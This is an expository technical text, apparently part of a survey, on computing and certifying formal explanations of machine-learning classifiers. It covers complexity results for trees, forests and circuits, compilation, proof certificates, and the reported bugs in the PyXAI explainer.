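The size of network a method can handle depends on the strength of its guarantee. In their experiments, Gomes and colleagues computed minimal explanations, guaranteed over the whole feature space, for networks with fewer than 100 neurons. With a guarantee that covers only inputs near the instance, the experiments in *FAME* produced minimal explanations for convolutional networks with about 1,000 neurons. Explanations that may not be minimal have been computed for networks with about 6,000 neurons.

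Nobody seems to have published an abductive explanation for the decision of a whole transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The MILP encoding doesn't carry over exactly, because a transformer multiplies its internal signals by one another and so wouldn't become linear even if every switch were fixed.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closest, but explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end. It studies circuits, small parts of a transformer that researchers have isolated because they seem to perform a particular task. A solver can test whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a declared domain, or whether its decisions stay the same under changes that are irrelevant to the task. If a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic description of it instead.

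## Models that can be explained in polynomial time, and compilation into them

The deletion algorithm makes one entailment check per feature, so it finds an explanation in polynomial time whenever the check takes polynomial time. For neural networks and tree ensembles, every known checking method takes exponential time in the worst case. For several simpler models, a check takes little more than one pass through the model, and the algorithm needs no solver.

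| Model | How to check a set of features | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | see whether any path to another class is still open | polynomial |
| Monotonic classifier | run the model on two extreme inputs | polynomial |
| Linear classifier, naive Bayes | add up the worst-case losses | polynomial |
| Decision diagrams and similar circuits | plug in the values and count solutions | polynomial |
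| Rule lists, tree ensembles, neural networks | call a solver | exponential in the worst case |

Researchers can also rewrite a hard model in one of the easy forms, a step known as compilation.

### Decision trees and their redundant conditions

To check whether a set of features X guarantees the class that a decision tree gives an instance, we examine every path that ends in a different class. X blocks a path if the path requires a value that the instance doesn't have for some feature in X. If X blocks all of these paths, it guarantees the class. If X doesn't block one of them, giving the features outside X the values that path requires produces a counterexample.

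*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) runs the deletion loop with this test. The loop can start from the features on the instance's path, which guarantee the class. Each test takes one pass over the tree, so the total time is at most quadratic in the size of the tree.

The textbook tree from the first section predicts whether a user reads or skips a text. For a short text by a known author in an old thread, the tree tests length, thread and author, and predicts "reads". Two paths lead to "skips", one for long texts and one for short texts by unknown authors in old threads. Even if the thread may vary, the text's length rules out the first path and its author rules out the second. If the length or the author could also vary, one of these paths would become possible. The explanation is therefore {length, author}, and the condition on the thread is redundant.

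In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found redundant conditions on paths in almost all the kinds of decision tree they examined, including trees from textbooks and provably optimal trees. This matters because many people treat the path as the explanation, which is largely why decision trees are considered interpretable. One tree for tic-tac-toe positions, built by a tool that aims for small and readable trees, has a path that tests five squares. Xs in the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough for its prediction, so at least three of the five tests are redundant. In a published tree for predicting reoffending, one path tests prior offences, age and juvenile crimes, but the juvenile crimes make no difference to the prediction.

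The redundancy can be arbitrarily large, and using a better tree doesn't always reduce it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of 20 conditions. Any tree for this rule must test all 20 before refusing an applicant who meets none, because an untested condition might have been true. An applicant who meets only the condition tested last on that path is approved after the same 20 tests, but that one condition is a complete explanation.

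Starting from the path limits the loop to features that the path tests. For a short text in a *new* thread by a known author, the path doesn't test the author, so the loop finds {length, thread} and never {length, author}.

Contrastive explanations are even easier to find in a tree. Each path to another class gives one candidate, which is the set of features on which the instance disagrees with the path. The contrastive explanations are the subset-minimal candidates, so an instance never has more of them than the tree has leaves. Finding a smallest abductive explanation, however, is NP-hard even for a single tree.

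### Monotonic and linear models

A classifier is monotonic if its classes are ordered and raising a feature's value never lowers the class. For example, a lender may promise that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. We can check whether fixing the features in X guarantees the prediction by running the classifier twice, once with all the other features at their lowest values and once with them at their highest. Every input that matches the instance on X lies between these two inputs, so its class lies between the two classes returned. X therefore guarantees the prediction exactly when both runs return it.

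With two classes, one run of the classifier is enough to test a set of features. The lender's rule (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3 is monotonic, so testing {1,2} at (1,1,1) only requires running it on (1,1,0), and the result is approval. Testing {1} only requires running it on (1,0,0), and the result is refusal. The model of the lender with 20 rules of two conditions each is also monotonic. An applicant who meets none of the 40 conditions has 1,048,576 abductive explanations, but finding one takes only 40 runs.

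This method doesn't use the model's internal structure, so it works even for a neural network, provided that the network was designed to be monotonic. However, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* that identifying the monotonic features of a model that has already been built is intractable for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, although it is easy for decision trees.

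A linear classifier adds up one contribution per feature and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for an income, 3 for having no debts, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for a long-standing address, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all four has 11 points, 5 more than necessary. Freeing features can lower the total by at most their combined points, so the approval is guaranteed as long as the free features are worth no more than 5 points together.

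Freeing the features with the smallest losses first removes the address and the guarantor, for a total loss of 3 points. Freeing the debts as well would bring the total to 6, so they stay, and so does the income. The explanation is {income, no debts}. No other order frees more features, so this is also a smallest explanation. *FAME* uses a similar limit on the total loss for neural networks, but its losses are only upper bounds, while the losses here are exact.

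A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the overall probability of a class by one factor for each feature. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the check works the same way. Izza and Marques-Silva add that for both kinds of model, an algorithm can list all the explanations with a polynomial delay between one and the next.

### Why random forests are harder

Worst-case losses can't be added across the trees of a forest, because the worst cases in different trees may require incompatible feature values. In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation of a forest's prediction is Dᴾ-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this unless P = NP.

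Dᴾ contains the problems that combine one question in NP with one in coNP. Checking whether a set of features is an abductive explanation is such a problem. The set must guarantee the class, which is a coNP question because a single counterexample refutes it. Every feature in the set must also be necessary, which is an NP question because one counterexample per feature confirms it.

The proof of hardness starts from formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of terms. Deciding whether a term is a prime implicant of a DNF formula was already known to be Dᴾ-complete. Given a formula with n terms, the proof builds a forest that computes the same function:

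1. For each term, add a tree that tests the term's literals one after another. It votes 1 if they all hold and 0 as soon as one fails.
2. Add n − 1 trees that consist of a single leaf and always vote 1.

The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so n votes make a majority. If the formula is true, at least one of its terms holds, and that term's tree and the n − 1 constant trees give class 1 at least n votes. If the formula is false, all n term trees vote 0 and the forest predicts 0. The prime implicants of the formula are therefore the abductive explanations of the forest's class 1 predictions, and a fast algorithm for recognising these explanations would also recognise the prime implicants.

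The lender's rule has two terms, x1 ∧ x2 and x3, so its forest needs two term trees and one constant tree. For (1,1,0), the trees vote 1, 0 and 1, so the forest outputs 1 (approve). For (1,0,0), they vote 0, 0 and 1, so it outputs 0 (refuse).

*Finding* an explanation is hard for the same reason. The proof adds an extra condition y to every term of a DNF formula and considers an input on which the new formula is true. If the original formula is always true, the new one is equivalent to y, so {y} is the only explanation for that input. Otherwise, {y} is not an explanation. An algorithm that quickly found even one explanation of a forest would therefore also quickly decide whether a DNF formula is always true, which is coNP-complete. Audemard and colleagues showed that even a single entailment check is coNP-complete for forests. These results concern the worst case, and solvers still explained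 most of the forests in the earlier experiments in under a second.

The construction also shows that a readable model may be hard to explain. A DNF formula is a set of rules, any of which is enough for approval. Audemard and colleagues compared seven families of classifiers on nine tasks, including finding one abductive explanation and counting the inputs in a class. All nine tasks take polynomial time for decision trees, but unless P = NP, none does for DNF formulas, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees or two kinds of neural network.

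Some hard problems become manageable when a particular quantity k, such as the length of the explanation or the number of rules, is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if an algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c, where n is the size of the input and c is a constant, so the exponential part depends only on k. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) translates trees, rules and ensembles into Boolean circuits and gives one general algorithm for circuits with a sufficiently simple structure. However, finding a contrastive explanation with at most k features probably isn't fixed-parameter tractable in k for sets of if-then rules, though it takes polynomial time for a single tree.

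### What decides the difficulty

The deletion loop works because adding a feature never breaks a weak explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show how much depends on this monotonicity in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They define a value v(S) for each set of features S and look for a minimal S with v(S) ≥ δ. For an abductive explanation, v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when S is fixed and the other features are random. With δ = 1 and a distribution that can produce every input, this is the usual definition. For a contrastive explanation, v(S) is the probability that the class changes when only S varies. A *global* explanation uses the average of either value over all inputs, and so describes the whole model instead of one decision.

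For a single decision, the deletion loop can return more features than it needs when δ is below 1. The lender's refusal of (1,0,0) is an example, if every input is equally likely and the probability of refusal must be at least δ = 0.6. Fixing x3 = 0 alone gives a 75% chance of refusal. Fixing x1 = 1 as well lowers it to 50%, because an income helps an applicant. If the loop tries to drop feature 2 first, it must keep that feature, because {1,3} reaches only 50%. It then drops feature 1, keeps feature 3 and returns {2,3}, although {3} is enough.

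Bassan and colleagues prove that the averaged values never fall when a feature is added. As a result, a minimal global explanation of a decision tree can be found in polynomial time when the features are independent, while a minimal probabilistic explanation of one decision is NP-hard to find. They prove the same contrast for neural networks and tree ensembles if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. This second result doesn't cover inputs outside the dataset, so it doesn't contradict the hardness of explaining forests. A global explanation also doesn't show why the lender refused a particular applicant.

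For exact explanations of a single decision, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, give a general criterion. A way of representing functions allows one abductive and one contrastive explanation to be found in polynomial time if it supports three operations in polynomial time:

- conditioning, which plugs in values for some of the features
- consistency, which tests whether any input makes the result true
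- validity, which tests whether every input makes it true

The entailment check first conditions the classifier on the fixed features. These features guarantee a prediction of 1 exactly when the conditioned classifier is valid, and a prediction of 0 exactly when it is inconsistent.

By this criterion, a DNF formula's decisions are easy to explain for only one of the two classes, because conditioning and consistency checks are easy for DNF but validity checks are not. If the formula is a set of approval rules, a refusal is easy to explain, since the check only has to confirm that the fixed features violate every rule. Approvals are harder to explain because they require a validity check.

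d-DNNF circuits support all three operations. They apply negation only to single variables, the inputs of an AND gate share no variables, and the inputs of an OR gate are never true together. The formula (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3 violates the last condition when all three variables are true, but x3 ∨ (¬x3 ∧ x1 ∧ x2) computes the same function and satisfies it. One can count the solutions of such a circuit by multiplying the counts at each AND gate and adding them at each OR gate, doubling a branch's count for every variable it doesn't mention. The circuit is valid if all 2^n assignments are solutions and inconsistent if none are.

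To test whether {1,2} guarantees the approval of (1,1,1), we condition on x1 = x2 = 1, which leaves x3 ∨ ¬x3. Both values of x3 satisfy this formula, so {1,2} guarantees the approval. Conditioning on x1 = 1 alone leaves x3 ∨ (¬x3 ∧ x2), which is satisfied by only three of the four assignments to x2 and x3, so {1} fails. Listing further explanations still requires the map solver described earlier, but Huang and colleagues need only one SAT call for each explanation.

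### From decision diagrams to complete reasons

In 2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche compiled Bayesian network classifiers into ordered decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that several branches can lead to the same node. In an ordered diagram, every path tests features in the same order, each at most once.

Sharing nodes can make a diagram much smaller than a tree. For the lender with n rules, a diagram can test a1 and b1, then a2 and b2, and so on. It needs only two nodes per rule, or 40 for 20 rules, because all the ways of failing a rule lead to the same next node. A decision tree for the same 20 rules has over a million leaves, because each path to a refusal gives one clause of a CNF over the features, and any CNF for these rules over those features needs at least 2^n clauses. The order of the tests matters just as much. A diagram that tests all the a's before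 any of the b's needs at least 2^n nodes, because each combination of true a's must lead to a different node.

Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason, introduced in 2020, captures all the explanations of a decision in one formula. A single pass over a suitable diagram can compute it. A leaf becomes "true" if it has the predicted class and "false" if it doesn't. Suppose a node tests x and the instance has x = 1. Let A be the formula for the branch that the instance takes and B the formula for the other branch. The node's formula is

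A ∧ (x ∨ B)

because A must hold in any case, and B must hold too unless x is fixed.

Suppose the lender's diagram tests x3, then x1, then x2. At (1,1,1), the node for x2 gives x2, the node for x1 gives x1 ∧ x2, and the root gives x3 ∨ (x1 ∧ x2). The prime implicants of the root's formula, x3 and x1 ∧ x2, are the abductive explanations {3} and {1,2}. Its prime implicates, x1 ∨ x3 and x2 ∨ x3, are the contrastive explanations {1,3} and {2,3}. At (0,1,1), the node for x1 gives "false" and the root gives x3, so {3} is the only abductive explanation.

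The formula also yields the smallest number of features that must change to flip the decision. Ji and Darwiche count 1 for each literal, then take the minimum at each AND gate and the sum at each OR gate. For x3 ∨ (x1 ∧ x2), the result is 1 + 1 = 2, the size of both contrastive explanations.

When features have more than two values, a general reason is more informative. In Ji and Darwiche's example, a classifier predicts that Susan, who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight, is susceptible to a disease. One abductive explanation is her age and blood type A, while the general version also allows type B. The extra information matters more for changing the decision. An ordinary contrastive explanation consists of Susan's weight and blood type, but only some changes to them flip the prediction. A normal weight with type O would flip it, while being underweight with type AB would not.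 A general contrastive explanation lists sets of values, and any change that takes the features outside those sets flips the prediction.

All of this is fast once the circuit exists, but the circuit may be enormous. According to de Colnet and colleagues, many functions provably have no d-DNNF circuit of less than exponential size, even some whose solutions are easy to count by other means. They also report that compiling a CNF takes time polynomial in the size of the formula and exponential only in the treewidth of the graph that connects each clause to its variables. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

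### What Tseitin variables leave in a circuit

Widely used d-DNNF compilers, such as C2D, DSharp and D4, accept only CNF, so a circuit must first go through the Tseitin transformation. The compiled result then contains auxiliary variables. Replacing every auxiliary literal with "true" removes these variables correctly, as explained in the section on added variables, but it can leave behind parts that compute nothing.

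Derkinderen illustrates this with a formula that is the lender's rule in other letters. Its encoding is (z ∨ x3) together with z ↔ (x1 ∧ x2). Suppose the compiler branches on x3 first. If x3 is true, the clause z ∨ x3 holds and the value of z no longer matters, but the definition of z is still there, so the compiler builds a subcircuit for it:

(z ∧ x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (¬z ∧ ¬(x1 ∧ x2))

Removing z leaves (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ ¬(x1 ∧ x2), which is always true. Derkinderen calls such a leftover a Tseitin artifact. If the compiler branches on z first, no artifact appears.

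Derkinderen finds the artifacts by counting the solutions of every subcircuit in one pass. If a subcircuit with k features has 2^k solutions, it is always true and can be removed. For a lender with two rules, (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), the compiled circuit has size 16. Removing the auxiliary variables reduces it to 11, and then removing the artifact reduces it to 6.

Dropping a variable could also break determinism, the property that the inputs of an OR gate are never true together. If only z makes two branches mutually exclusive, they might overlap once it is dropped. Derkinderen cites a 2023 proof by Kiesel and Eiter that dropping z preserves determinism when the other variables define z. The full Tseitin encoding allows only one value of z for each input, so no input can satisfy one branch with z = 1 and the other with z = 0. The one-sided encoding can allow both values for the same input, so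 it doesn't guarantee that determinism is preserved.

Derkinderen measured the effect on two sets of benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Circuits | Average reduction in size | Circuits with artifacts | Average further reduction in those, from removing artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-counting competitions | 65 | 68.3% | 27 | 24.0% |
| Mainly logic programs | 180 | 81.1% | 155 | 30.6% |

Removing both the variables and the artifacts made the circuits 22.2% smaller on average than removing the variables alone. In an extreme case, a program about drawing cards, removing the variables shrank the circuit from 111,937 to 27,516, and removing the artifacts as well shrank it to 641.

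None of these benchmarks is a classifier, so the percentages may not apply to classifiers. Artifacts mostly come from ORs whose inputs can be true at the same time, as the lender's rules can. The paths of a decision tree are mutually exclusive, so a single tree should produce few artifacts.

### Building class formulas without auxiliary variables

For random forests, Ji and Darwiche avoid the problem by feeding each tree's own circuit over the features into a sorting network. With three trees T1, T2 and T3, the middle output is

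(T1 ∨ T2) ∧ ((T1 ∧ T2) ∨ T3)

which is true exactly when at least two of the trees vote for the class. The result is a class formula over the features alone, and it stays small because it is a circuit and not a CNF.

They compared the circuits with decision diagrams that an earlier method had built for forests on 19 datasets. The table shows all four datasets on which the diagrams were smaller, and four on which the circuits were far smaller.

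| Dataset | Trees | Circuit: nodes | Circuit: seconds | Diagram: nodes | Diagram: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appendicitis | 50 | 1,792 | 0.07 | 1,118,961 | 444.73 |
| segment | 15 | 8,734 | 0.55 | 9,216,490 | 1,630.89 |
| waveform-21 | 15 | 2,202 | 0.08 | 33,892,041 | 593.29 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 3,836 | 0.24 | 9,124,186 | 2,544.07 |
| iris | 100 | 25,125 | 2.05 | 1,802 | 2.58 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 100 | 4,100 | 0.21 | 15 | 0.16 |
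| threeOf9 | 100 | 4,680 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.12 |
| xd6 | 100 | 4,610 | 0.20 | 46 | 0.22 |

The times for the diagrams come from another paper, so they are not directly comparable. That paper's own method was about 13 times faster on average than the method in the table, though its diagrams were about three times as large. At that speed, the diagram for appendicitis would still take over half a minute.

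The forests may also differ. A three-node diagram is a single test with two leaves, so the threeOf9 forest would depend on only one feature. Every decision would then have exactly one abductive explanation, but Ji and Darwiche's forest for this dataset has 2.75 per decision on average. The two papers must therefore have compiled different forests. The differences on datasets like waveform-21 are too large for this to explain, but the small diagrams do show that 100 trees can together compute a very simple function.

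The sorting network alone doesn't make explanations easy to compute, because its circuits are generally not d-DNNF. To obtain complete reasons in linear time, Ji and Darwiche run the same network on decision graphs instead of plain circuits. Each comparator must combine two graphs so that no path tests a feature for values that earlier tests have ruled out. They have no useful bound on how long this takes. The table gives averages for one class formula.

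| Dataset | Trees | Plain circuit: nodes | Plain circuit: seconds | Tractable version: nodes | Tractable version: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appendicitis | 100 | 2,298 | 0.1 | 310,011 | 2,056.3 |
| ionosphere | 16 | 288 | 0.1 | 581,795 | 454.7 |
| waveform-21 | 9 | 551 | 0.1 | 341,053 | 156.1 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 1,576 | 0.1 | 2,560,011 | 3,154.9 |
| iris | 100 | 8,851 | 0.7 | 119 | 3.9 |
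| threeOf9 | 100 | 2,355 | 0.1 | 39 | 1.1 |

The forests that are simple enough for small diagrams also shrink here, while most of the others grow by a factor of at least 100. In this experiment, the forests for seven of the 19 datasets had fewer than 50 trees, whereas the plain circuits remained manageable with 1,000 trees. The largest circuit took about five and a half minutes.

Once Ji and Darwiche had the tractable version, they could list all the abductive explanations of an appendicitis decision in 0.01 seconds on average. However, in the time it takes to compile one class of that forest, a SAT-based explainer could produce about 2,000 explanations, even at one second each. Compilation is therefore useful mainly when someone wants every explanation of many decisions by the same model. Even then, a decision can have too many explanations to list quickly. On the ionosphere data, each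 decision had 761 on average, and listing them took 77 seconds.

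## Checking that an explanation is correct

Everything so far assumes the software works. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, points out that the guarantees of formal explanations only matter if people can check the explainers for bugs. One way to do this is for the explainer to output a certificate with each explanation, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

### What a certificate contains

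An abductive explanation X carries two claims: fixing the features in X guarantees the class, and no feature in X is superfluous. Its certificate therefore consists of

- a proof that the encoding of "the model predicts another class" has no solution while the features in X are fixed, and
- for each feature in X, one input of another class that agrees with the instance on all the *other* features in X.

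The proof that {1,2} explains the lender's approval of (1,1,1) uses clauses 3, 4 and 7 from the Tseitin encoding, with ¬o as the unit clause.

| Line | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | z ∨ ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 | definition of the AND gate |
| 4 | o ∨ ¬z | definition of the OR gate |
| 7 | ¬o | the lender refuses |
| 8 | x1 | fixed feature |
| 9 | x2 | fixed feature |
| 10 | z | from 3, 8 and 9 |
| 11 | o | from 4 and 10 |
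| 12 | contradiction | from 7 and 11 |

Two inputs complete the certificate. The lender refuses (0,1,0), which keeps x2 but not x1, so feature 1 is necessary. The lender also refuses (1,0,0), so feature 2 is necessary. The certificate for {3} is shorter. Clause 5, o ∨ ¬x3, together with x3 and ¬o gives a contradiction, and (0,0,0) shows that feature 3 is necessary.

The deletion loop produces the whole certificate as it runs. With the order 3, 1, 2, its first test shows that {1,2} is enough, and the other two find the counterexamples (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). In general, the certificate consists of one proof, that the final set is enough, and the counterexample found for each feature the loop kept. For each of the congressman's shortest explanations, it contains one proof and nine voting records as counterexamples.

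For a contrastive explanation, the roles of inputs and proofs are reversed. The certificate for {1,3} contains one input, (0,1,0), which shows that changing features 1 and 3 can change the class. It also needs two proofs, one that changing feature 1 alone cannot change the class and one that changing feature 3 alone cannot. The main claim of a contrastive explanation can therefore be tested by running the model once, while that of an abductive explanation always requires a proof.

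The inputs take up little space, but the proof may be enormous, because some small formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs.

### The links between the model and the explanation

An explanation passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the user, and each can introduce an error.

| Link | Possible error | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training library | it predicts by a different rule from the textbook's | comparing its predictions with the encoding's |
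| Exported model | a constant is missing or a threshold has been rounded | comparing its predictions with the original's |
| Encoder | it treats ties wrongly or omits the order of thresholds | testing the encoding, or proving the encoder correct |
| Solver | it overlooks a counterexample | checking the proof |
| Explanation algorithm | it drops a necessary feature or keeps a superfluous one | checking the whole certificate |

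Anyone can run the certificate's inputs on the deployed model without the encoding. If the model puts each of them in another class, no feature in the explanation is superfluous, even if the encoder has bugs. False counterexamples, such as those from one-sided clauses with the wrong unit clause, fail this test.

The proof does not rule out a faulty encoding, because it concerns only the encoded formula. The two-tree forest described earlier computes x1 ∧ x2, but its faulty formula yields a certificate for the explanation {1} at (1,1). The proof is valid and the forest rejects (0,1), as the certificate requires, so every check succeeds. But the explanation is wrong, because the forest also rejects (1,0), where x1 is still 1.

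A tester can look for errors in an explanation by fixing its features, choosing random values for the others and checking whether the prediction changes. A single change refutes the explanation. But if only one in a billion matching inputs gets a different prediction, a million random tests will almost certainly fail to find one.

### Proofs from SAT solvers

When a SAT solver reports a solution, checking it takes one pass over the clauses. When it reported "no solution", users once had to trust the solver, which may have thousands of lines of heavily optimised code. Modern solvers can write a proof that no solution exists, usually in the DRAT format.

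A DRAT proof is a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause, which is false under every assignment. For most steps, the checker assumes that the new clause is false, then repeatedly finds clauses with only one literal that can still be true and sets that literal to true. If this leads to a contradiction, the new clause follows from the earlier ones. For {1,2}, the proof needs no intermediate clauses and is a single line containing the empty clause. The checker starts from x1 and x2, derives z and o as in the table, and reaches a contradiction with ¬o.

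A DRAT proof can also add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, provided that adding it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This lets a proof define new variables, using the rule Tseitin studied in 1968. Other lines delete clauses the proof no longer needs, so the checker doesn't have to search them.

Even with deletions, the checker may have to search for the right clauses at each step, so a successor format, LRAT, lists them. If x1 and x2 are clauses 8 and 9, the LRAT proof for {1,2} lists clauses 8, 9, 3, 4 and 7, in that order. A checker that only follows such a list can be small enough for researchers to prove it correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Another format, VeriPB, supports reasoning with cardinality constraints and other linear inequalities over Boolean variables.

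The proof that settled Schur Number Five, a problem about colouring the integers, took up about two petabytes. Explanations of the tree ensembles tested so far should need much smaller proofs, because most explanations took only seconds to compute and only one of the solver calls has to go into the certificate. If an explainer passes the fixed features as assumptions, it can repeat that call at the end with the features written as ordinary clauses and save only that proof.

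The risk is greater with the MaxSAT solvers used for boosted trees, where a wrong bound on another class's lead can make a wrong explanation pass as correct. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* describes 100 hours of tests on millions of generated problems. The tests found previously unknown failures, from crashes to incorrect bounds, in almost all of 43 solvers from recent competitions. Three solvers that produce certificates also failed, though an independent checker should reject a certificate that doesn't support the solver's answer.

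None of these formats records where the clauses came from. A checked proof removes only the need to trust the solver, but most of the faults that researchers have documented in a published explainer were outside the solver.

### The faults in PyXAI

PyXAI is a Python toolkit from the University of Artois in France that computes formal explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva tested it in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*. All four have worked on formal explainers of their own.

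*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes how a single solver call either proves that an explanation guarantees the prediction or returns a counterexample. Further calls can find more counterexamples to show when the explanation fails. The procedure was meant for explainers that give no guarantee, but it works for an explanation from any source. Huang and his co-authors distinguished abductive explanations that did not guarantee the prediction from those that did but contained superfluous features. They also counted contrastive explanations with superfluous features.

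They found both kinds of fault. PyXAI's developers replied on their website in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They admitted one bug in how the toolkit broke ties in random forests with two classes, which led to incorrect explanations. They describe such cases as not very frequent in the published results and expect them to be even rarer in forests with more trees. An odd number of trees would rule them out. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list the fix under version 1.1.1.

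Explanations with superfluous features were much more numerous, and here the developers rejected the criticism. They said that PyXAI uses a different definition, in which an explanation consists of conditions from the trees instead of feature values. Their example has a numerical feature A and a yes/no feature B, and the forest says yes exactly when

(A > 5 ∧ ¬(A > 30)) ∨ (A > 5 ∧ ¬B)

By the definition used in the preceding sections, the only abductive explanation for the instance A = 25, B = 0 is {A}, because A = 25 is enough by itself to determine the prediction. PyXAI gives two explanations, "A is over 5 and not over 30" and "A is over 5 and B is false". A test that checks only which features occur would count B as superfluous in the second. But the second explanation also covers the instance A = 40, B = 0, which A = 25 does not cover.

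The developers argue that such conditions are more useful for finding errors in a model. Suppose A is a patient's age, B records a vaccination, and the model decides whether the patient may have a certain drug. A doctor who knows that children must not take the drug may see nothing wrong with "age 25", but will notice from "over 5" that the model would approve the drug for a six-year-old.

Their argument is sound for superfluous features, and they note that some of their critics had also published work on more general explanations. But the argument does not justify an abductive explanation that fails to guarantee the prediction. If a set of conditions guarantees the class, then fixing the features in those conditions at the instance's values also guarantees it, because the instance satisfies the conditions. An explanation that fails the test for guarantees is therefore wrong under both definitions.

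The two sides also disagreed about some contrastive explanations. In one example for a random forest, Huang and his co-authors reported that PyXAI had returned a condition on feature 1, x1 ≤ 6.5, although changing that feature could not change the class. According to PyXAI's developers, this happens only if the user leaves out the domain theory, the constraints that relate conditions on the same feature. With these constraints, PyXAI returns a condition on feature 7 instead, which is correct. The developers say the same about an example with boosted trees.

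These constraints serve the same purpose as the order clauses for the Iris flower. Any correct encoding of numerical features includes them, so a toolkit that lets users omit them makes it easy to get a wrong answer. But the developers are right that nobody can judge an algorithm's output against a specification it wasn't written for, so a certificate should state which definition and feature space it uses.

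### When the proof is about a different model

A later version of the toolkit corrected a less visible error. XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, adds the trees' scores to a constant called the base score. Newer versions of XGBoost store this constant differently. According to PyXAI's notes for version 2.0.0, the toolkit therefore produced wrong predictions and explanations with XGBoost versions newer than 1.7.3.

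With two classes, XGBoost converts the base score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) before adding it to the sum of the trees' outputs. A base score of 0.5 becomes 0, so an explainer that ignored it would still be correct. A base score of 0.2 becomes about −1.39. If the trees' outputs for an applicant sum to 0.9, the total is −0.49 and the model predicts a refusal, but an explainer that left out the constant would calculate 0.9 and explain an approval instead. With more than two classes, adding the same constant to every class's score doesn't change which class has the highest score.

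Comparing the predictions for the instance would expose this error, but it doesn't expose every mismatch. As described in the section on tree ensembles, scikit-learn's random forests average the probabilities in the leaves, while textbook forests count votes. Suppose the lender uses three trees. Tree 1 tests whether the applicant has both an income and no debts, tree 2 tests for a guarantor, and tree 3 always votes to approve. By majority vote, this forest computes the lender's rule. Its leaves contain these probabilities of approval:

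| Tree | If the test succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1: x1 ∧ x2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2: x3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3: no test | 0.55 | – |

At (1,1,1), the average is 0.68, so both rules approve. An explainer that encodes majority voting returns {3} for this applicant, with a correct proof and the input (0,0,0), which both rules refuse. The predictions match and the certificate passes. But for (0,0,1) the average is (0.10 + 0.60 + 0.55)/3 ≈ 0.42, so scikit-learn's forest refuses an applicant with a guarantor, and the explanation is correct only for a forest that uses majority voting.

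Random tests with x3 fixed would find this error quickly, because the averaged forest refuses three of the four applicants who have a guarantor. Encoding the averaging rule itself, as Izza and colleagues do with MaxSAT, avoids the error.

Ties are harder to find by testing because they may be rare. Written definitions often don't specify how to break them. For example, Izza and colleagues define an ensemble's prediction as the class with the largest total weight, which doesn't determine the class if two totals are equal. The library's code always picks a class in such cases, and the encoder has to pick the same one.

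Rounding can change the prediction when two classes tie. Suppose a boosted-tree model gives the first class a score of 0.6 and the second class scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from three trees. In exact arithmetic the totals are equal, and the model predicts the first class if it breaks ties by class order. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, so the model predicts the second class. Adding them in the opposite order gives 0.6, and the model predicts the first class.

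An encoder could reproduce the rounding bit by bit, but the resulting addition circuits are hard for SAT solvers. Using a safety margin takes less computation. A rival class then counts as a winner whenever its score comes within a small distance of the predicted class's score. If this distance exceeds the largest possible rounding error, the guarantee also holds for the rounded model, but some explanations will contain unnecessary features.

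### Explainers proved correct in advance

One can prove once that the program always returns correct explanations, rather than check each one. Hurault and Marques-Silva did this for monotonic classifiers in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (2023), using Coq, a proof assistant that can also extract an executable program from a verified algorithm.

The algorithm is a version of the deletion loop that doesn't call a solver. As Marques-Silva describes it, the program keeps two inputs, v_L and v_U, which both start as copies of the instance. To test whether a feature can be freed, the program sets it to its lowest value in v_L and its highest in v_U. If the classifier still gives both inputs the predicted class, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the program restores the feature's original value in both.

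A correctness proof must show that v_L and v_U have the predicted class after every round, and that every input matching the fixed features lies between them. It must also show that each feature the program restored is still necessary at the end. The proof uses monotonicity only for the inputs between v_L and v_U, so a weaker property is enough. Hurault and Marques-Silva later proved that the same algorithms work for a larger family they call stable classifiers.

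They ran the extracted program and report that the approach scales. Speed is easier to achieve with monotonic classifiers because the program needs no solver. A verified explainer for neural networks or large forests would need a fast solver, which takes far more work to verify than a loop. It would probably be easier to verify the loop and encoder, use an ordinary solver, and check its proofs with a verified checker.

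The theorem proves the explanations correct only for monotonic classifiers, so someone still has to establish that the model in use is monotonic. Users also have to trust Coq, the extraction step and the compiler, though many other projects rely on these and so test them.

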